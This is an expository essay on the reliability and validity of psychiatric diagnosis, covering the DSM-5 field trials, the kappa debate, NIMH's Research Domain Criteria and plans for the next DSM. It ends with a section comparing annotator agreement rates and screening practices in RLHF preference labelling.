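The differences between sites are as informative as the averages. For bipolar I disorder, kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, and the confidence intervals don't overlap, so the combined figure of 0.56 describes neither site. Clinicians at both sites had the same written criteria and the same short training, so the difference must come from the patients, the clinicians or the way they worked. For disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new childhood diagnosis, kappa was 0.49 at the site that drew mostly on hospital inpatients, but only 0.06 and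 0.11 at two sites that saw mainly outpatients. Regier and colleagues suggest that the patients were the reason, because the disorder is easier to recognise when it is severe and when staff can watch a child over time.

### Why agreement was lower than before

Kappa was 0.65 for major affective disorders in the first phase of the DSM-III trials and 0.28 for depression in the DSM-5 trials. Clinicians interviewed patients separately in both trials, but the figures are not directly comparable because the DSM-III category also included bipolar disorder. If one clinician diagnosed depression and the other bipolar disorder, that counted as agreement in the DSM-III trials but not in the DSM-5 trials. Another difference is that the clinicians who volunteered for the DSM-III trials chose their own patients.

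The trials for the fourth edition are an even less suitable comparison. According to Clarke and colleagues, the researchers selected patients who were likely to have the disorder being studied, excluded many who also had other disorders, and used interviewers thoroughly trained in a particular diagnostic instrument. In many of the reliability tests, both clinicians watched the same videotaped interview.

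Agreement can be much higher when two raters judge the same interview than when each conducts a separate one. *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* reports both kinds of test for one structured interview, with about 100 women in each. When a second rater worked from an audio recording of the first interview, kappa for one common diagnosis was 0.89. When the women had a second interview, it was 0.69. Both tests used the same structured interview, criteria and kind of patient. In the reliability studies for ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification, both clinicians also attended the same interview, as *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* notes, so their results are probably more comparable to the higher figure. The same is true of agreement between annotators who label the same pair of answers,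 since they all see identical material.

Regier and colleagues explain the fall mainly by comorbidity, the presence of several disorders in one patient. For example, a veteran might have nightmares, feel hopeless, worry constantly and drink too much. One clinician records PTSD, major depression, generalised anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another decides that PTSD explains everything and records only that. They agree on PTSD but disagree on the other three diagnoses, although they may have heard much the same story. This happened less often under DSM-III, because a strict hierarchy let a more serious diagnosis rule out a less serious one. Later editions removed much of the hierarchy, which gave clinicians more opportunities to disagree.

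This explanation fits the Houston results, where kappa was high for PTSD and low for depression. But Regier and colleagues offered it after seeing the results, and the trial had no comparison group of patients with a single disorder. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, instead attributes the low agreement on major depression to its broad criteria. They cover everyone from gravely disabled patients to people who never seek treatment, which creates many borderline cases. Both explanations could be right, and the trial can't show how much each contributed.

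### The dispute over standards

Psychiatrists began arguing about the results before anyone had seen them. In January 2012, Helena Kraemer, a statistician on the DSM-5 task force, and four colleagues published an article on how much agreement to expect. They called a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and said that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They argued partly that other doctors do no better. *DSM-5 Emphasizes Diagnostic Reliability* (Psychiatric News, 2012) reports that they cited kappas of 0.36 and 0.60 for diagnosing anaemia from the lining of the eyelid, and of 0.07 to 0.26 for findings in pelvic examinations.

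Spitzer, Janet Williams and Jean Endicott, who had all worked on DSM-III or the research behind it, objected. Psychiatric researchers had long treated anything below 0.4 as poor, and the DSM-III trials had reached 0.66 across all Axis I diagnoses when clinicians interviewed patients separately. They also doubted that the medical examples set a standard. One example, a study of skin infections in children, had found kappas of about 0.4, which the doctors who ran it had called poor. A commentary in *Psychiatric Times* described the new threshold as "a drastic lowering of the bar".

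Kraemer and her colleagues replied that earlier trials had produced inflated kappas, and that a standard should reflect the reliability of diagnoses doctors find useful in practice. They also narrowed their defence of kappas between 0.2 and 0.4, saying these might be acceptable for rare disorders, where a small amount of random error can overwhelm a weak signal.

Low prevalence can lower kappa, but it doesn't explain the poor agreement on the diagnoses that caused the most concern. Major depression affected between 19 and 37 per cent of patients at the four adult sites that tested it, and generalised anxiety disorder affected 20 per cent at its one site. Clinicians in Toronto reached a kappa of 0.75 for borderline personality disorder, even though only 4 per cent of their patients had it.

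Spitzer's side also had a weak point, because the DSM-III figure of 0.66 came from patients the volunteers had picked. It does not show that ordinary clinicians can reach 0.66 with whichever patients come in. Kraemer's side seems right that the old numbers were too high, but 0.28 still seems low for such a common diagnosis, as Spitzer's side argued.

The argument was partly about how to describe a given level of agreement. Clarke and colleagues used kappa for diagnoses and intraclass correlation for the rating scales, on which patients or clinicians scored the severity of symptoms. A value of 0.50 counted as "good" for a diagnosis but "questionable" for a rating scale. They explain that the standard for rating scales comes from psychological tests such as IQ tests, and they describe such standards as suggestions. That is reasonable, but it means that "good" reflects what the researchers expected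 of a diagnosis and is very little evidence of what the diagnosis can predict.

### Whether validity costs reliability

Kraemer and her colleagues also suggested that psychiatrists might have to accept a small loss of reliability to gain validity. Whether that is a good bargain depends on the size of the loss. Since random error multiplies the true score's correlation with any outcome by the square root of reliability, new criteria predict better only if

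new true-score correlation / old true-score correlation > √(old reliability / new reliability)

If reliability falls from 0.65 to 0.60, the true-score correlation has to rise by about 4 per cent to compensate, which a modest improvement in the criteria might achieve. If reliability falls from 0.65 to 0.28, the correlation has to rise by more than 52 per cent, which is impossible if it was already above 0.66, since no correlation can exceed 1.

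Accepting lower agreement can be worthwhile when the old criteria left out something important because clinicians found it hard to judge. Restoring "lack of guilt" to antisocial personality disorder might lower kappa and still produce a better diagnosis. Another reason to accept lower agreement is that clinicians can reduce random disagreement by seeing the patient again or asking a colleague, but neither makes up for a symptom that the criteria omit.

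Relaxing the old hierarchy is probably the best real example. Regier and colleagues say that a large community survey in the 1980s showed how much useful clinical information the strict hierarchy would discard. The editorial adds that anxiety markedly reduces the effect of antidepressants in people with depression, so a clinician who records both conditions has learned something about treatment. Recording both probably lowers agreement somewhat. But when the DSM-5 field trials tested a separate category for the mixture, mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, kappa was about zero, which means that two clinicians could not use the category consistently.

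The trade-off between reliability and validity can't justify the figure for major depression, because DSM-5 left that disorder's criteria unchanged. For generalised anxiety disorder, the team analysed the results under both the old and the proposed criteria, and reliability hardly differed, though nobody had shown that the revision improved validity.

A proper test would have pairs of clinicians apply both versions of the criteria to the same patients. Researchers who did not know the diagnoses would then follow the patients for several years and record recovery, response to treatment and illness in relatives. If the new version had a lower kappa but predicted those outcomes better, the claim would hold for that disorder. The trials' own check on validity was much weaker because it compared diagnoses with symptom ratings from the same pair of visits. Those ratings can agree with a diagnosis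 even if neither predicts what happens to the patient later.

Some evidence suggests that a more repeatable method can give different answers from a more thorough one. *Does method matter?* compared a structured interview with a fuller assessment, based on several interviews, in 55 patients on their first admission to hospital. Kappa between the two methods was only 0.21. *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair in Schizophrenia* (Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues, 2023) drew on a larger body of evidence and found only "fair" agreement between structured and ordinary interviews for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Neither result shows which method is closer to the truth, because the fuller assessment also depends on judgment. But they do show that psychiatrists cannot assume a structured interview simply gives the same diagnoses as an ordinary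 one more consistently.

### Why 0.69 and 0.28 are not like for like

In May 2026, Weiyi Xie and colleagues published a meta-analysis in *JAMA Network Open* of how often a second structured diagnostic interview gave the same result as the first. HealthDay (2026) reports a pooled kappa of 0.69 from 46 studies of 8,146 adults, with averages of 0.72 for substance use disorders and 0.65 for other mental disorders. Averages for individual disorders ranged from 0.55 for non-affective psychoses, such as schizophrenia, to 0.81 for opioid use disorder.

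The 0.69 for standardised interviews is an average over many disorders, including the substance use disorders that raise it, so comparing it with the 0.28 for major depression does not prove that such interviews more than double agreement. The figure for depressive disorders alone is a closer match. NovoPsych's *Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews in Behavioural Health*, a blog post by a company that sells psychological tests, gives it as roughly 0.63 to 0.64.

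That still leaves a large gap. Both figures come from repeat assessments, so a shared interview doesn't explain most of it. Fixed questions probably explain an important part, because they reduce information variance, which the DSM-5 trials left in. The mix of patients and the skill of the interviewers may also have differed. Xie and colleagues did not compare standardised interviews with ordinary ones, so their study doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the questions.

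The results behind the pooled figure also varied widely, and the authors estimate that 93 per cent of this variation reflected real differences between studies instead of chance. NovoPsych reports that, for mental disorders, the authors could not explain the variation by any factor they tested, including the choice of interview, the time between interviews and whether the participants were patients. So a clinic that adopts a standardised interview has no good reason to expect 0.69 in particular.

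The authors were dissatisfied with a kappa of 0.69, which the DSM-5 team would have called "very good". Gizmodo quotes their warning that a repeat interview would reverse the first result "for a substantial proportion of patients". If a fifth of the people in a clinic have a disorder and kappa is 0.69, about a quarter of those diagnosed at the first interview would not be diagnosed at the second.

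*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) found limited agreement even when doctors had the same information about a case. The study sent written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries. Each doctor read up to two of nine cases and chose from a list of 30 diagnoses. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48, and two doctors who read the same case agreed about 55 per cent of the time. Experience made no significant difference. The doctors were not told to work through the official criteria, so the result reflects their ordinary judgment more than the criteria.

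A kappa or an alpha is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose the cases, whether the raters saw the same material, how they gathered their information and how broad the categories were. The same is true of a published agreement rate for preference labels. A rate from one group of annotators and one set of prompts may be a poor guide to agreement in the next group, just as the Mayo Clinic's kappa of 0.73 for bipolar disorder was a poor guide to agreement in San Antonio.

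### Why kappa does not rank diagnoses by validity

The DSM-5 table does not rank disorders by validity, because the order of agreement changes with the cases. In the DSM-5 trials, clinicians agreed more about schizophrenia than about depression. In Boberg and colleagues' study, which used written cases, 88 per cent of doctors gave the expected diagnosis for the one depression case, but between 37 and 54 per cent did so for the three schizophrenia cases. The depression case was fairly typical, while several of the schizophrenia cases had prominent symptoms that suggested something else.

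Some diagnoses have high kappas because their signs are easy to establish. Laura Duncan, senior author on the 2026 meta-analysis, suggested that standardised interviews work better for conditions with clearer behaviours or timelines than for those that depend on personal experience. People can usually say whether they took opioids last month more easily than whether a suspicion is a delusion. That would give opioid use disorder a higher kappa than psychosis even if both diagnoses were equally valid.

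Clinicians' shared habits can also raise kappa. The team tested the PTSD diagnosis at two sites that treated many veterans, where clinicians had good reason to expect it. In Houston, 37 of the 39 patients sampled for mild brain injury received a PTSD diagnosis from at least one clinician, while only 21 received a diagnosis of mild brain injury. Perhaps nearly all of them did have PTSD. But if clinicians at a veterans' hospital tend to attribute a wide range of symptoms to trauma, they will agree about PTSD whether or not they are right. We can't tell from the kappa of 0.69 which explanation is correct.

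A diagnosis with a kappa near zero can predict almost nothing, and Psychiatric News (2012) reported that the Association had substantially revised or withdrawn the three diagnoses rated "unacceptable." But a high kappa does not show that a diagnosis identifies a single disease. Regier and colleagues give the example of fever, which doctors can measure reliably but which has many causes. Two nurses with thermometers would agree about fever more often than two psychiatrists agree about schizophrenia, yet the patients with fever might have influenza, malaria or an infected tooth.

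## Research Domain Criteria: the attempt to define disorders without expert consensus

In April 2013, a few weeks before DSM-5 appeared, Thomas Insel publicly criticised the DSM's approach to diagnosis. Insel was then director of the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main US government funder of psychiatric research. He wrote in *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013) that the strength of every edition of the DSM had been reliability and that "the weakness is its lack of validity". He called the manual a dictionary at best. Its diagnoses rested on a consensus about clusters of symptoms, not on any laboratory measure. He compared this to classifying diseases in the rest of medicine by the nature of chest pain or the quality of a fever. Both symptoms have many possible causes, and chest pain can come from a blocked artery or a pulled muscle.

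Insel also argued that the DSM hindered research. Scientists looking for a biological marker of depression usually reject any marker that does not pick out the people with a DSM diagnosis. Insel compared this to deciding that electrocardiograms (ECGs) are useless because many patients with chest pain have normal ones. An ECG is useful because it separates patients who have the same complaint. If scientists judge every new measure by whether it matches the diagnosis, they can never find out that the diagnosis is wrong. In the same way, a developer who judges every measure of helpfulness by annotators' votes cannot discover errors in those votes.

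Insel announced that NIMH would be "re-orienting its research away from DSM categories" and towards the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework it had begun in 2009. A clinical trial, for example, might enrol every patient at a mood clinic instead of only those who met the criteria for major depression.

Many journalists and bloggers took this to mean that NIMH was abandoning the DSM. Fifteen days later, Insel and Jeffrey Lieberman, the president-elect of the American Psychiatric Association, issued a joint statement. Psychiatric News Alert's *Lieberman, Insel Issue Joint Statement About DSM-5 and RDoC* (2013) quotes them as calling the two systems "complementary, not competing". They agreed that the DSM and the World Health Organization's classification offered the best information available for diagnosing patients, but said this was "no longer sufficient for researchers". Insel's original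 post had already described RDoC as a research framework and not a clinical tool, so the statement was less of a retreat than it may seem.

### How RDoC works

A researcher who uses the DSM usually starts with a diagnosis and looks for its cause. RDoC researchers start with a normal function, such as responding to danger or learning from rewards, and study how it goes wrong in people with any diagnosis or none. Cuthbert and Insel (2013), in *Toward the future of psychiatric diagnosis*, set out 23 of these functions, which they call constructs, in five domains:

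| Domain | Examples of constructs |
|---|---|
| Negative valence | acute threat, potential threat, loss |
| Positive valence | reward learning, habit |
| Cognitive systems | attention, working memory |
| Social processes | attachment, understanding other people |
| Arousal and regulation | sleep and waking, biological rhythms |

NIMH later added a sixth domain, for movement. Each construct is a dimension running from normal to abnormal, and either end may be a problem. Too much fear can be disabling, while a complete lack may accompany aggressive or psychopathic behaviour.

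Researchers can measure a construct at several levels, called units of analysis, from genes, molecules and cells to brain circuits, bodily responses, behaviour and self-report. This follows Campbell and Fiske's advice to measure the same trait by methods as different as possible.

Acute threat, or fear, shows how the scheme works. NIMH defines it as activation of the brain's defensive system to protect the organism from perceived danger. NIMH's *Acute Threat ("Fear")* lists cortisol among the molecules and parts of the amygdala among the circuits, but it lists no genes. It also lists bodily responses such as heart rate, sweating and startle, behaviours such as freezing and avoidance, and self-reports such as a questionnaire about fears.

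Insel, Bruce Cuthbert and colleagues launched the project in a 2010 paper, *Research Domain Criteria (RDoC)*, which suggested a study of this construct. Researchers would recruit every patient who came to an anxiety clinic, measure how strongly each one startled under threat, and see how that related to fear, distress and symptoms.

*Revisiting the seven pillars of RDoC* (Morris, Sanislow and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar study that another team ran later. Patients with various anxiety disorders imagined a scene that frightened them personally and then a neutral one. The researchers measured how much heart rate and startle differed between the two scenes, and used the difference to sort the patients into five groups from least to most reactive. About 70 per cent of the most reactive group had a specific fear such as a phobia, and about 70 per cent of the least reactive group had a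 disorder of more general distress, such as generalised anxiety. Diagnosis was therefore related to how strongly patients reacted, but roughly three in ten patients at each end did not fit the pattern.

The less the patients reacted, the more their condition interfered with their lives. One would expect the opposite if a stronger reaction meant a worse disorder, and a study of phobia patients alone would probably have missed this pattern. The finding also makes it harder to say what the reaction measures. Perhaps long illness blunts the body's response, or some patients imagine frightening scenes less vividly.

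### Experts still chose the constructs

Insel objected that the DSM rested on consensus, but RDoC's constructs also came from meetings of experts. NIMH held a workshop of about 30 to 40 specialists for each domain. NIMH's *Negative Valence Systems*, the record of the March 2011 meeting that defined acute threat, lists "an agreed upon definition" of each construct among the meeting's goals.

NIMH had proposed fear, aggression and distress as the constructs for this domain. The participants found distress too vague, moved most kinds of aggression elsewhere and ended with five constructs. They included "sustained threat" provisionally, because they were not certain it was separate from the others. They noted that the body's main stress-hormone system responds to pleasant events as well as threatening ones, but kept it on the list of measures because they thought it important. Campbell and Fiske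 would have counted its response to both as a failure of discriminant validity.

Unlike the DSM, the Research Domain Criteria required each construct to have evidence of both a behavioural function and a brain circuit that carries it out. The experts separated acute threat from potential threat partly because animal studies had linked the two to different brain areas. This requirement is better than agreement alone, but Morris and colleagues accept that nobody turned it into systematic rules and that critics can fairly call it under-specified.

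### Whether the domains match the data

If RDoC's domains reflect how the brain is organised, tasks from the same domain should produce similar brain activity. *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework* (Quah, Jo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 84 maps of brain activity from 19 studies and 6,192 people. It used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying patterns that could explain the similarities among many measurements. One set of models grouped the maps by RDoC domain, and another derived groups from the data.

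When grouped by RDoC domain, 32 of the 37 maps used to build the models fitted their assigned domain well, so the domains are not arbitrary. But the best model with groups derived from the data fitted better overall. It included a general factor for activity common to nearly all the tasks and split the tasks from the cognitive and negative valence domains across several factors. "Negative valence" may therefore combine several things, as critics say "major depression" does.

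A model that takes its groups from the data has an obvious advantage on that data over one whose groups experts chose beforehand, so Quah and colleagues also tested the models on the remaining maps and on a different kind of map from another database. The data-driven approach generally performed better in these tests too, although one version did unexpectedly badly on the remaining maps.

A follow-up, *Refining RDoC Using Individual-Level Task fMRI Factor Models*, by Quah, Pirzada and colleagues, analysed individuals instead of group averages and included people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Symptom severity was related to how closely people's brain activity matched the data-driven patterns, but less strongly, or not at all, to how closely it matched patterns built on RDoC's domains. This is more relevant to psychiatry than the first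 study because symptoms are evidence that doesn't come from brain scans.

Behavioural data give RDoC somewhat more support. *Mapping Research Domain Criteria using a transdiagnostic mini-RDoC assessment in mental disorders* reports that four of the domains fitted data from a mixed group of patients and healthy people, and did so better than a single factor, but only after the researchers dropped some items about reward. *Exploring the latent structure of behavior using the Human Connectome Project's data* started without RDoC's domains and found four others: mental health, cognition, processing speed and substance use. Neither result settles which list of domains is right, because factor analysis can only group the measures that researchers put in. For example, a study that never asks about drugs will not find a factor for drug use.

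### Why well-known tasks measure individuals poorly

RDoC also needs ways to measure each construct in individual people. Many of psychology's laboratory tasks seem suitable. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of the letters in a printed word. They are slower when the word "red" appears in blue than when the word and the colour match, and the size of the delay is supposed to show how well a person can suppress an automatic response. The effect is among the most dependable in psychology, and every laboratory that tried to reproduce it in one large project succeeded.

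Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, tested whether people also score similarly when they repeat tasks like this. They gave seven well-known tasks to 154 students in three groups and repeated the tasks about three weeks later. They measured test-retest reliability with the intraclass correlation.

| Measure | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Stroop task, delay | 0.60 and 0.66 in two groups |
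| Flanker task, delay | 0.40 and 0.57 in two groups |
| Stop-signal task, stopping time | 0.36 and 0.49 in two groups |
| Navon task, delay from small letters when naming the large one | 0 |
| Questionnaire on impulsiveness | 0.70 to 0.91, depending on the scale and group |

The effects are dependable partly because nearly everyone shows them to a similar degree. Such small differences between people make the effects easy to detect in an experiment with a small group, but they also lower the intraclass correlation.

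In the flanker task, people report which way an arrow points while neighbouring arrows point the same way or the opposite way. The score is the delay, meaning how much slower people respond when the arrows conflict. In the first group, reliability was 0.74 for speed when the arrows matched and 0.66 when they conflicted, but only 0.40 for the delay. A person who is generally quick is quick in both conditions, so subtraction removes much of the variation between people. If practice made little difference between sessions, the figures imply that people's true delays had a standard deviation of about 12 milliseconds, while the measurement error was 15 milliseconds.

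By the square-root rule, a task with a reliability of 0.36 can correlate at most 0.60 with anything, including a patient's response to treatment. That ceiling is not much higher than the 0.53 for a diagnosis of major depression in the DSM-5 trials. The comparison is rough because the students were healthy. Patients may differ more from one another, which would raise the task's reliability.

Some tasks meant to measure the same ability also correlated weakly, and low reliability explained only part of this. The Stroop and flanker tasks are both supposed to measure control over one's responses, but the delays on the two correlated at only 0.14. Hedge and colleagues estimated that the correlation would be only about 0.25 even if both measures were perfectly reliable. Two other tasks correlated at 0.52, which rose to 0.90 after the same correction. Some of these tasks therefore seem to measure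 much the same thing, and others do not, even though psychologists use the same name for what they are supposed to measure.

Hedge and colleagues stress that their results do not invalidate the tasks. A task that ranks individuals badly can still reveal a large average difference between patients and healthy people, or show how a mental process works. But RDoC is meant to help choose treatments for individuals, which requires telling them apart. The questionnaire was much more repeatable than most of the tasks, although that could partly be because people describe themselves the same way each time, accurately or not.

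Better task design can improve reliability. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that modified tasks gave reliable scores for individuals in under 100 trials each. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* tested more than 250 people over several days. It found that reliability rose with the number of trials, but that a stable score may require more than one session.

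A group that NIMH convened to recommend tasks for RDoC found that many lacked basic data on test-retest reliability, and in 2018 NIMH invited grant applications to improve the tasks. RDoC had begun as a response to a manual that was reliable but perhaps not valid, but its researchers then had to work on the reliability of their own measures.

### What RDoC has delivered

The launch paper set a test for new biological measures, which would have to predict how patients fare or which treatments help them. The paper acknowledged that the project might fail.

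According to Morris and colleagues, who include leaders of RDoC, grants from its 17 dedicated funding calls had led to more than a thousand papers by 2022. This count measures activity, but some of the work does address the test. Researchers divided children with ADHD into three groups by their emotional traits, and these groups predicted the children's later outcomes better than the standard measures did. Another team gave a drug to patients who had lost the ability to feel pleasure, whether their diagnosis was a mood disorder or an anxiety disorder. Compared with a placebo, the drug increased activity in a brain region involved in reward, and this increase went with an improvement in the pleasure patients reported.

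These results are promising, but they have not changed ordinary care. No regulator has approved a treatment that a company developed explicitly on RDoC's principles, and clinicians still diagnose with the DSM or the World Health Organization's classification. Morris and colleagues write that RDoC's domains and constructs do not necessarily define valid clinical entities. They also want researchers to treat the official list of constructs as examples, because they fear it could become another system that determines what people study.

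The psychiatrist Awais Aftab points out in *RDoC more than a decade later* that the 2010 paper described mental illnesses as "brain disorders", a phrase that does not appear in the 2022 review. He welcomes the change and thinks Insel oversold the project.

In July 2026, NIMH's *RDoC Funding Opportunities* listed no active calls dedicated to RDoC and 20 expired ones. NIMH still invited researchers to propose their own RDoC projects. The lack of an active call is weak evidence that NIMH has lost interest, because the wider National Institutes of Health now also announces research priorities through a list of "highlighted topics".

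### Validity, usefulness and revision

Psychiatrists disagree about what to do with diagnoses that nobody has shown to be valid. Ghaemi thinks validity has to come first. Insel had called the DSM a dictionary, and Ghaemi and Ruffalo reply that "a false dictionary is worse than useless, it is misleading." They would have more confidence in a diagnosis the more the evidence from symptoms, genetics, course of illness and biological markers agrees.

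Kendell and Jablensky would keep a diagnosis of unproven validity if it is useful to clinicians. They treat usefulness as a matter of degree that depends partly on the purpose. Insel's own example supports them. "Chest pain" is a poor name for a disease, but it is a very useful category for an ambulance crew, who can use it to decide who needs an ECG at once. It would be a terrible way to choose patients for a heart drug trial.

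For clinical work, Kendell and Jablensky seem to have the better case. Cuthbert and Insel themselves say that effective treatments exist for depression, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and researchers usually tested those treatments on people selected by diagnosis. Diagnoses that were worse than useless could hardly have led to treatments that work. Ghaemi's position is stronger for research into causes, where a category that mixes several illnesses can hide the cause of each. Even in the clinic, a diagnosis often narrows the choice of treatment less than one would hope, since doctors prescribe the same antidepressants for depression and many anxiety disorders.

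The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler has argued that classification can improve through successive revisions. The first version only has to be good enough for researchers to collect the evidence needed to correct it. The original plan for DSM-III was similar, and this approach can stall in the same way if researchers and committees never depart from the current definitions.

The evidence may also conflict. If family studies favour a broad definition of a disorder and follow-up studies favour a narrow one, a committee cannot choose between them by collecting more data of both kinds. In *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity*, Aftab writes that Kendler came to recognise this problem and suggested that committees openly use values to decide such cases. Aftab also describes a proposal by the philosopher Nicholas Zautra, who points out that RDoC and its rivals each have their own standard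 of validity. Zautra would compare them, for now, by their usefulness, such as how well they predict the course of an illness and the response to treatment. The launch paper had proposed much the same test for RDoC.

### Plans for the next DSM

In January 2026 a committee of the American Psychiatric Association published five papers on the future of the manual. *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) says that the committee may rename it the *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual* and proposes an assessment in four parts:

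1. the patient's circumstances, daily functioning and quality of life
2. biological factors, including any validated biomarkers
3. one or more diagnoses, at different levels of detail and severity
4. symptoms that occur across many disorders, such as anxiety

A clinician who knows little about a new patient could record a broad category such as "psychosis" and make a specific diagnosis later. That would probably raise agreement, because two clinicians would only have to agree on the broad category, as in the DSM-III trials.

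In *The Future DSM* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Aftab reports that the committee wants an online manual that is continually updated as evidence arrives. The committee accepts that the DSM's categories are not natural kinds (divisions that exist in nature independently of anyone's purposes), but thinks clinicians cannot wait for perfect ones. Cuthbert, who helped launch RDoC, co-leads the subcommittee on biomarkers, which reports that no biomarker is yet accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, except in Alzheimer's disease. One candidate is a genetic score for schizophrenia. People in the top tenth have 2.3 times the odds of a diagnosis, but the score may add little to what a doctor learns by asking about family history.

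Aftab supports much of the plan but wants the manual to show how strong the evidence is for each diagnosis. Schizophrenia and disruptive mood dysregulation disorder appear to have equal standing in it, although researchers have validated schizophrenia far better. He suggests summarising each diagnosis's reliability, its stability over time and how well it predicts outcomes. He also asks the committee to explain its thresholds. Spitzer reportedly said that the manual requires five symptoms for depression because "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much". Aftab's other main complaint is that the four parts leave out psychological factors such as personality.

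Ghaemi and Ruffalo object that the plan adds biomarkers and social context to diagnoses that may not be real. Ruffalo would rank the diagnoses by strength of evidence, much as Aftab suggests, while Ghaemi prefers his own replacement criteria. Both think the best option may be to abolish the manual, let clinicians rely on textbooks and research, and use the World Health Organization's codes for insurance claims. This would not eliminate expert consensus, because committees of experts write those codes too.

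Other critics think the focus on biology is mistaken. *Is It Time to Rethink Psychiatry's Diagnostic Bible?* (Sears, 2026), written for a website critical of mainstream psychiatry, reports on an editorial that rejects both more categories and more biomarkers and calls instead for attention to personal experience, relationships and social context.

Whether biomarkers could answer Ghaemi and Ruffalo depends on how researchers find them. About 27 per cent of people with depression have raised levels of a protein linked to inflammation, and these patients seem to respond better to certain antidepressants than to the most common kind. This may help a doctor choose a drug, but the research started with people already diagnosed with depression, so it can't show whether depression is the right category. Other researchers sorted people with psychosis into three groups by brain activity, eye movements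 and thinking skills, and each group included people with different diagnoses. If those groups predicted response to treatment better than the diagnoses do, psychiatrists would have a reason to redraw the categories. So far, the only evidence of this is a preliminary finding that one measure of brain activity may help predict who benefits from the drug clozapine.

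## Preference comparisons in RLHF: how much annotators agree and how the label is made

Like psychiatrists, developers have no objective test to check their labels for helpfulness against, so much of what they know about the quality of preference labels comes from how often people agree on them. The best-known agreement figures come from three papers, published from 2020 to 2022, that established RLHF for language models. The models in those papers are long out of date, but the methods for choosing annotators and cleaning up their labels are less so.

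### How often people agree

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. Annotators read two summaries of a post and recorded which was better and how sure they were. On the comparisons that researchers had labelled most heavily, annotators agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time (±2 points) and researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time (±4 points), so the difference may be due to chance. In the data that trained the reward model, annotators agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time.

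*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to requests that people had sent to OpenAI's models. The screened annotators agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. A second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed about 77 per cent of the time.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic did not select annotators by agreement. When they checked afterwards, their researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63 per cent of the time.

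For choices between two answers, kappa is roughly twice the agreement rate minus one.

| Source | Who was compared | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | annotators with researchers | 77% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | annotators with each other | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | screened annotators with each other | 73% | 0.45 |
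| Ouyang and colleagues | unscreened annotators with each other | 77% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | annotators with researchers | 63% | 0.26 |

Annotators all read the same text, so the closest psychiatric comparison is a joint interview, in which the volunteers in the DSM-III trials reached an agreement of 0.78. The comparison is loose because two summaries from one model may differ much less than two patients do.

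Agreement also depends on the mix of cases. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarising project, it ranged from about 65 per cent, for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 per cent, for the most proficient on the easiest, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.30 to 0.70. They left out any comparison on which either person was indifferent, which probably raised their figures.

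A more recent dataset shows that agreement can be very low when the material is hard. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals. Before any discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53 per cent of the time, a kappa of about 0.06.

Psychiatrists could debate diagnostic reliability using kappa statistics, but many AI developers don't publish figures for annotator agreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers that found no agreement statistics in most of the methods sections.

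### From hiring an annotator to recording a label

A published agreement rate depends on the steps developers took before calculating it. Some of those steps remove mistakes, some remove annotators who would have disagreed or cases they would have disagreed about, and many do both.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, lists agreement with other annotators and agreement with experts as two standard screens for hiring annotators. Stiennon and colleagues kept people who met minimums for speed and for agreement with the researchers, and dismissed the lowest performers as the project went on. Ouyang and colleagues aimed for at least 75 per cent agreement, both on comparisons and on flagging sensitive text, but treated this as a soft cut-off. Some teams have also selected a smaller group of annotators who perform well, for example by agreeing often, whom *A Survey of Large Language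 Models* (2023) calls "super raters".

Screening annotators by how often they agree with the researchers removes error when it rejects people who rush or misunderstand the task, but it can also reject careful people who have different preferences. Suppose two-thirds of applicants prefer thorough summaries, as the researchers do, and agree with them on 80 per cent of trial comparisons. The other third are just as careful but prefer brevity, and agree on 68 per cent. A cut-off of 75 per cent will keep most of the first group and reject most of the second. The final team will agree more often, even though none of its members has become more accurate.

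It is hard to say how much of this happens in practice. The gap between 77 per cent agreement for Stiennon's selected annotators and 63 per cent for Bai's unselected ones might come from screening, but people may also find open-ended conversations harder to judge than summaries. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, unscreened annotators agreed slightly more than screened ones, so screening alone can't explain the differences in agreement.

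Annotators get written instructions. Stiennon and colleagues listed six qualities of a good summary: whether it captured the essence of the post, then clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Qualities near the top counted for more, but the instructions gave no firm rule for weighing them against each other and said annotators would learn to do so through practice and feedback. During training, annotators saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why.

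These guidelines serve some of the same purpose as psychiatry's operational criteria. But anyone can read and criticise a rule like "five symptoms out of eight", whereas the annotators partly learned the researchers' taste from examples.

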